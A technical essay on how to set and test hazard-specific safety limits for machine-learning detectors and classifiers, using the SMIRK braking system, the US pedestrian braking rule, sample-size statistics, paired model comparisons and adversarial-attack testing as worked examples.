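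The paper arrives at three requirements for the detector. It must find a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The paper does not show the arithmetic that leads to 95%, so a reader cannot check whether it matches the acceptable number of missed signs.

Paterson and colleagues then replace the three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which brings back the problem with averages. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs without false alarms and never finds the other 10% has an average precision of 0.90, but it misses twice as many signs as the original requirement allows. They do ask developers to show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three requirements. Reporting the three figures separately would show this directly.

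The stop-sign example tests robustness to rain, fog, glare, lighting, obscured signs and damaged signs, but does not include deliberate attacks. Hawkins and colleagues treat a security requirement as a safety requirement only if it affects how safety-critical the model's output is. A requirement to resist attacks that hide pedestrians from a braking system would clearly qualify. To find such cases, the University of York guidance extends Hazop, a method in which a team uses a list of guidewords to ask how each part of a system could go wrong. The extended version adds security guidewords and puts security experts on the team.

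### SMIRK's requirements and test results

SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into one requirement for each hazard. To prevent missed pedestrians, the system must recognise a pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. To prevent ghost braking, it must reject objects that do not resemble its training data.

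They then set numerical limits and tested them on 208,884 simulated images that had played no part in training.

| Hazard | Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrian | Images with a miss, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Missed pedestrian | Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
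| Ghost braking | False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, and adding the safety cage brought it within the limit. The cage removed 307 false positives but raised the number of missed pedestrian images within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972, about nine extra misses for each false positive removed. Separate limits for the two hazards reveal this trade-off, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

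Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. However, the 3.2% for missed pedestrians is an average across the three figures in the test images: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. Of the 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, 2,546 were of the road worker. Each figure appears in about 30,700 images within that distance, so SMIRK missed the road worker in at least 8.3% of his images, which is over the 7% limit.

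SMIRK's developers did examine children separately. They considered them the most troublesome group and found that the system missed them in only 0.81% of images within 50 metres. SMIRK must also recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, so a limit that holds only on average over three pedestrian figures is hard to defend. The training data include no road worker, which probably explains why the safety cage rejected so many of the road-worker images.

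The average miss rate also depends on the mix of pedestrian figures in the test images. In the Swedish accident data that Borg and colleagues used, the pedestrian was a man in 57% of fatal cases, but only a third of SMIRK's test images of pedestrians show a man. If the results for the road worker held for all men, weighting by fatal accidents would raise the miss rate within 50 metres from 3.2% to about 5%.

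The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The measured 2.3% meets only the looser limit. The 93% limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and earlier research inspired the limits on misses and false positives, so these limits are not estimates of acceptable harm.

Tests of the whole system gave better results, although they were few. SMIRK started to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, four of them with the road worker, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking hardly slowed it. A claim about recognition can therefore be true even when the car hits someone.

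SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with other objects, but the objects were only spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator contains only the objects its users add, so these tests are weak evidence about ghost braking on real roads.

None of the tests involved an attack, so the safety case supports no security claim. A team that hardened the detector would have to choose a new threshold and repeat every test in the table, with the results broken down by figure. It would also have to consider attacks on the cage, because an attacker could cause a missed pedestrian by fooling the detector or by making the cage reject the image.

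### The US pedestrian braking rule

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets separate criteria for the same two hazards. For missed pedestrians, it requires the car to warn the driver and brake in time to avoid touching a test mannequin. The tests include adults who cross the road, stand in it or walk along it, and a child who steps out from behind two parked cars. Test speeds range from 10 km/h to a maximum of 50 to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario.

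For ghost braking, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate and between two parked cars. In each case, any braking it adds to the driver's must be less than 0.25 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

The rule applies to the whole car, so it does not matter whether the camera, the radar or another component detects the mannequin. The test therefore accounts for backup components, but only in the scenarios it covers. The child mannequin appears only in daylight, for example, so a car could pass even if adversarial training had made its detector much worse at recognising children at night. The ghost-braking tests cover just two situations, both in daylight.

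Manufacturers do not have to comply yet. As of August 2026, the deadline in the Code of Federal Regulations was 1 September 2029 for most new vehicles. On 24 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving it to September 2031. The proposal is still open to public comment, although NHTSA's announcement is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA says current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light, and it asks for data on false braking.

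The car industry is also challenging the rule in court. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reported in April that the case had been on hold since February 2025.

If the rule takes effect in its present form, it will set a minimum for each hazard in ordinary driving. It includes no deliberate attacks in its tests, so a manufacturer could not cite a pass as evidence for a security claim.

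## What evidence each hazard needs

A claim that a hardened detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians must be tested on enough pedestrians, and images of other classes do not count toward that number. A detector that misses 2% of pedestrians would still find all 30 in a test of 30 more than half the time, so a perfect score on that test is weak evidence for the claim. The number of pedestrians needed depends on the claimed limit, the confidence required and the number of misses observed.

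### How many cases one hazard needs

If a detector misses a share p of pedestrians, the chance that it finds all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that the miss rate is below a limit L, this chance must be small when p equals L. If δ is the risk of error the team accepts, a test with no misses needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − L)

For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the formula gives 298.1, so the test needs 299 pedestrians. A limit of 5% needs 59 cases, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 needs 2,995. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the limit gives a quick approximation. The 95% confidence means that a detector that misses 1% or more of pedestrians would pass the 299-pedestrian test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the detector being tested has a 95% chance of being within the limit.

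If a test has any misses, the team needs the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result. The table gives the smallest test size that supports a 1% limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence.

| Misses observed | Independent cases needed | Observed miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% |

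*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same bound to control policies learned by trial and error. It notes that the number of tests needed rises rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

The team has to set the number of cases and the permitted misses before testing. Suppose it plans for 299 cases, sees one miss and extends the test to 473. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

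The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class. At an accuracy of about 65%, roughly what adversarially trained models achieve on cats, the 95% interval is plus or minus three percentage points. That many images can support a claim that the model misses at most 1% of a class only if it makes four or fewer mistakes on them.

### What counts as one case

Frames of the same pedestrian are not independent cases, because they share the same clothes, light and usually background. If a camera records 40 frames of each person and the results for any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, those 40 frames provide about as much information as two independent images (40 / (1 + 39 × 0.5)). Testing on one frame each of 299 people is therefore far better than testing on 40 frames each of eight people, although the second test has more images.

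Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, measured the effect in simulations with 50 clusters of 100 to 300 observations, where a cluster might be one patient or one person's recordings. With strong correlation throughout each cluster, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.6 points for a sensitivity of 70%, when the true standard error was 5.0 points. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true sensitivity only 20% of the time. When the correlation faded between more distant observations, as it might in a long video, the intervals contained it 74% of the time. Calculating the standard error from the variation between clusters, instead of between single observations, raised the figure to about 94% in both cases.

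In driving data, even different pedestrians may not be independent if they appear in the same recording. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested car detectors that use lidar, a laser sensor, on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. When they counted each recording as one case, neither dataset had enough cases to show that the share of false detections stayed below any of the limits they considered.

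Independence also matters when a team converts a limit for the whole system into a limit per image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots about no-entry signs on the ground. The safety assessment allows a missed sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects it in at least six. If misses are independent, a miss rate of up to 12.4% per image meets the limit, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

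If the detector misses a sign in 10% of images, the calculation predicts about 5 missed signs in 100,000. But if it recognises each sign in either all 12 images or none, it misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that successive images are not independent and says the calculation can set the requirement but cannot verify that a detector meets it. Verifying this directly at 95% confidence would take almost 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign.

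### Several hazards at once

A team that accepts a 5% risk of error for each of ten hazards has more than a 5% risk of being wrong about at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the hazards, so each has δ = 0.005. A test with no misses then needs 528 cases per hazard instead of 299.

The team needs the correction to publish ten limits with 95% confidence that all ten hold, but not to make a single decision to release the model only if every hazard passes. If the model is unsafe for one hazard, it can be released only if it passes that hazard's own test, and the chance of this is at most 5% however many other tests there are (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026, *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*).

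Good models can still fail such a test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, has a 74% chance of missing none of 299 cases. If detectors for ten hazards all have that rate and the results are independent, the chance that all ten pass is 5%. With 1,049 cases per hazard and up to five misses allowed in each, that chance rises to over 99%. It is therefore usually better to plan for more cases than the smallest possible test requires.

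### Comparing the model before and after hardening

To see what adversarial training changed, a team should run the standard model and the adversarially trained model on the same images. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images includes 500 of pedestrians, each showing a different person, and that the standard model misses 10 of the pedestrians while the adversarially trained model misses 25.

| | Hardened model finds | Hardened model misses |
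|---|---|---|
| Standard model finds | 470 | 20 |
| Standard model misses | 5 | 5 |

The 475 images on which the models agree give no evidence about which is better. If hardening had made no difference, each of the other 25 would be equally likely to favour either model. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would then be 0.004. This calculation is the exact sign test, also called the exact McNemar test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses McNemar's approach to check whether language models have deteriorated after optimisation. Comparing 10 misses with 25 as if they came from separate sets of images would give weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.01.

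The pedestrian miss rate has risen from 2% to 5%, but the 15 extra misses lower overall accuracy on 10,000 images by only 0.15 points. At 95% accuracy, the sampling error is about 0.4 points either way, so nobody would notice the change in the overall figure.

The p-value is also valid only if the images are independent. If the 20 newly missed images showed only four people, the evidence of a general deterioration would be much weaker, though the team would know whose images to investigate.

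### How much loss is acceptable

A sign test can reveal harm, but a non-significant result does not show that the model is safe. Small tests rarely produce significant results, so a rule that approves any model without a proven loss rewards teams for testing less. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an update lowers a score by 20 points, the team tolerates a loss of 5, and the standard error is 10. They calculate that the update has a 56% chance of passing a rule that rejects only proven harm.

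A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team sets a margin, the largest loss it will accept, and approves the model only if the data rule out a larger loss. In the same example, the update has less than a 0.1% chance of passing.

For the pedestrians, let b be the number newly missed, c the number newly found and n the number of images. The approximate upper bound on the rise in the miss rate, at 95% confidence, is

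(b − c)/n + 1.645 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 20, c = 5 and n = 500, the observed rise is 3 points and the upper bound is 4.6 points. The hardened model therefore fails if the margin is 1 point but passes if it is 5 points, even though the sign test shows a clear deterioration. A team that chose the margin after seeing the result could decide whether the model passes.

The margin for each hazard should reflect the harm it causes. A team might accept a larger loss for less harmful errors, such as ghost braking or needless biopsies. The margin also has to fit within the absolute limit. If the limit on missed pedestrians is 3% and the standard model misses 2%, the margin cannot exceed 1 percentage point.

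Narrow margins need a lot of data. For a hardened model that is truly no worse, the sample-size formula from Hong and colleagues reduces to

n ≈ 6.18 × (share of cases on which the models disagree) / margin²

For an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence, when the models disagree on 5% of pedestrians, a test needs about 3,100 pedestrians for a 1-point margin and about 770 for a 2-point margin. Zhang and colleagues had too few test images for their small classifier of handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 per digit and a margin of 3 points. Their proposed replacements averaged 95.4% and 95.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the old model, but failed in every run. With 36 images, the cautious bound they used is about 41 points below the observed change, so no realistic model could have passed.

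### Results under different conditions

A limit that holds in daylight needs separate evidence for night. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a standard-trained detector on BDD100K, a large set of driving images. The detector detected 65% of people overall, 58% at night in rain, and 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

Rejecting a claim can take far fewer cases than supporting one. The 22 cases in fog are too few for a good estimate, since the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%. But they are enough to show that the overall figure of 65% does not apply in fog, as long as the 22 people did not all appear in just a few images.

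Patel and Jung distinguish three outcomes when a team applies a detector's settings in a new condition: the data show that false detections stay within a set limit, show that they exceed it, or are inconclusive. They chose settings that met the limit at short range or in clear weather. Counting each frame as a case, they found that some settings broke the limit at long range or in rain, while others met it only by rejecting most of the correct detections. They therefore ask teams to report the share of correct detections alongside the false ones.

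A team can include many foggy scenes to get enough cases, but must then correct any overall average. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) does this by weighting the result for each kind of case by how often it occurs in use. A limit for fog alone doesn't need this weighting.

### Evidence under attack

Clean and attacked results need separate entries because they support different conclusions. If a detector finds all 299 randomly chosen pedestrians, the team can estimate its miss rate on similar people. If an attack fails on all 299, the team knows that this attack rarely works, but a stronger one might succeed on many of them. Testing more pedestrians would make the estimate for the first attack more precise but wouldn't show how often a stronger one succeeds.

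Tests with random noise cannot show that a model resists deliberate attacks, because a random change is very unlikely to be the one an attacker would choose. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying models, including a braking system, by adding random disturbances to images of one class and calculating an upper bound on the failure rate. The result could support a claim about sensor noise, for example, but Levy and Perl say explicitly that the method does not measure resistance to deliberate attacks.

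The attack should aim for the mistake that causes the hazard. Ordinary PGD increases the loss on the correct label, and the tester counts any wrong label as a success. To make a pedestrian look like clear road, the tester instead reduces the loss on the harmful label z:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, z) )

Suppose an untargeted attack on 500 pedestrian images changes 150 labels to "cyclist" and 20 to "clear road", while an attack aimed at "clear road" succeeds on 90. A team that ran only the first attack could report a dangerous error rate of 4% when an attacker could achieve at least 18%. The tester should also attack pedestrians that the model already labels as cyclists. Evaluation software often skips these images because it already counts them as errors, but the car would still brake for them unless an attack changed the label to "clear road".

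For ghost braking, the tester attacks images of clear road to make the model label them as pedestrians. If several wrong labels would cause the hazard, the tester can target each one in turn and count an image as vulnerable if any attempt succeeds.

A certified bound covers every attack within the stated budget, including attacks nobody has tried. Suppose a certification method proves that no attack within the budget can make the model label 310 of the 500 images "clear road". The targeted attack has already succeeded on 90, so between 90 and 190 images are vulnerable, or 18% to 38%. The team still needs a confidence interval to generalise from these 500 pedestrians to others, and the certificate does not cover larger changes, such as a printed patch.

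An average certified score for a class is less useful because it doesn't show how the scores vary between images. Shah and colleagues suggest passing a model only if the GREAT Score of its worst class reaches a chosen threshold. But a class in which half the images score 0.5 and half score zero has the same average as one in which every image scores 0.25.

### A specimen evidence table

The table combines these elements for two hazards in driving and two in dermatology. All figures are illustrative. Each "at most" or "at least" is a one-sided bound at 95% confidence.

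| Hazard | Contributing error | Conditions | Limit | Clean result | Attacked result | Backup | Retest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Detector does not report a person in the car's path in time | Daylight, dry road, up to 50 km/h | Clean: 0.1% of encounters. Attacked: 5% | 1 of 5,000; at most 0.095% | Patch on clothing: 2 of 300; at most 2.1% | None: radar cannot brake alone | New weights, threshold or camera; new type of patch |
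| Ghost braking | Detector reports a person where there is none | As above | Clean: 1 per 10,000 km. Attacked: 10% of scenes | 0 in 35,000 km; at most 0.86 per 10,000 km | Roadside poster: 9 of 200; at most 8% | Radar must confirm an object | As above; new roads or signs |
| Missed malignancy | Classifier labels a melanoma benign | Adults, two camera models, light and dark skin separately | Clean: 5%. Attacked: 15% | Light: 12 of 400; at most 4.8%. Dark: 1 of 60; at most 7.7% | Pixel changes up to 2/255, light skin: 90 of 400; at least 19%. Dark: not tested | Doctor sees every lesion; caught 7 of the 13 misses | New weights, threshold or camera; different patients |
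| Needless biopsy | Classifier labels a benign lesion malignant | As above, both skin groups together | Clean: 20%. Attacked: not claimed | 260 of 1,500; at most 19% | Not tested | Second doctor cancelled 140 of the 260 | As above; new referral rules |

The two driving hazards meet both limits. The needless-biopsy row meets its clean limit and has no security claim. For missed malignancies on light skin, the clean result meets the limit, but the attacked result clearly exceeds it. The observed miss rate is lower on dark skin than on light skin (1.7% compared with 3%), but 60 melanomas with one miss are too few to support a 5% limit, so the entry should be "not determined". A new test with 181 melanomas and up to four misses allowed would settle it, and a classifier with a true miss rate of 1.7% would have about an 80% chance of passing.

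The backup column does not change whether the classifier meets its own limit. Seven catches out of 13 would also be weak evidence for relaxing that limit.

Evidence about ghost braking is hard to collect on the road. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out that once a car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't, so a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct the alternative from the recorded data, usually with a simulation that may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad also show that analysts can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from failure logs that don't separate misses from false alarms, even when they try to be cautious.

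### Retesting after retraining

After adversarial training, the team has to repeat the tests in every row. Zhang and colleagues set out a procedure that suits this case.

1. Keep the old model, and fix the hazards, margins and size of the test before looking at any test results.
2. Use separate development data to choose one new model, including the epoch at which to stop training.
3. Run the old and new models on the same fresh test cases.
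4. Release the new model only if it passes for every hazard. Otherwise keep the old one.

Choosing the model in step 2 matters because worst-class accuracy fluctuates between epochs. In a simulation with 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the margin allowed, Zhang and colleagues released a harmful model 97.5% of the time when they accepted any candidate that passed an uncorrected test. Dividing the permitted error among the candidates reduced the rate to 3.0%.

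If a model fails and the team retrains it, the next attempt needs new test cases, because the team may have adjusted the model to the old ones. Losses within the allowed margin can also add up. Five updates that each lose 1 point could together lose 5, so the team should compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor, and always check it against the absolute limit.

Keeping the old model is harder to accept when the update is meant to improve security. The standard model may still meet every limit on unaltered inputs but have almost no resistance to attack. The team then has to continue development, restrict where the system operates or drop the security claim. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses past clinical data to test a different approval rule, which requires an update to improve on the current model. Few hardened models would meet that requirement on unaltered inputs, so a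 non-inferiority margin is more realistic for the safety claim.

The attacked results can also become outdated if researchers publish a stronger attack, even when the model has not changed. The team should then repeat the attacked tests, but the clean results remain valid.

### Too many hazards for the data

The most practical objection is that nobody has enough data. Testing ten hazards in five conditions requires 14,950 independent cases for a 1% error limit, even if the model makes no mistakes, and almost 150,000 for a limit of 1 in 1,000. Direct testing is infeasible for rare and severe outcomes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) cites an estimate that showing automated cars have a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving.

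The team can avoid some of this burden. Less severe hazards can have looser limits, and a 5% limit needs only 59 cases. One set of pedestrian encounters can support several claims, and a tested backup may justify a less strict limit for the classifier. If there are still too few cases, the team can exclude the condition from the system's permitted use, for example by disabling automatic driving in fog. An average cannot replace the missing cases. If a test set of 10,000 images includes 22 people in fog, it provides only 22 cases of evidence about them.

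### Simulated and generated test cases

Simulation can supply thousands of rare encounters, which reduces sampling error but not the error caused by differences between simulation and reality. If a detector misses 0.5% of simulated pedestrians and 2% of real ones, a larger simulation only makes the estimate of the 0.5% rate more precise.

Evidence for a hazard needs variety as well as quantity. Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK with three simulated figures. For a claim about people's appearance, those figures count as three cases, however many images show them.

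*Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) warns that software which makes synthetic images look real may remove a pedestrian or move a lane boundary, making the image's label wrong. It adds that common scores for visual realism poorly predict how well a system performs on the images.

A better check is to run the same model on matched real and synthetic scenes. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) does this with Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates real drives frame by frame from the same camera positions. The paper keeps each model's weights and settings fixed and assesses the simulation separately for steering, drivable road and lane markings. A team that hardens its detector should repeat the check, since a model that has learned to ignore fine detail may respond differently to artificial textures. If the results on matched scenes agree closely, simulated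 cases can reasonably supplement real ones in the same conditions. They are most useful for finding failures, which the team can then try to reproduce on a track.

### Limits chosen after the results

If the limit on missed melanomas is chosen after testing, it can always be set so that the hardened model passes. A model that misses 4.8% could be given a limit of 5%, and one that misses 6.8% a limit of 7%. Levy and Perl would prevent this by having a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before any testing. They follow the example of aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They treat the choice as a value judgement with legal consequences, which engineers should not make while measuring the model.

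For most uses of classifiers, no authority has set such a number. The developer can still derive one from the sources that Hawkins and colleagues list: the performance of an existing system, standards, or the views of experts and users. The developer can then record the number, with the date, before the test begins.

A limit set early may be badly chosen. New evidence about stopping distances might show that a detector can safely miss more frames than the team assumed, or a clinic might find that patients tolerate fewer false alarms. Revising the limit is legitimate if the reason concerns the harm and would be just as good if the model had passed. The team should then report both limits and test the model against the new one on fresh cases.
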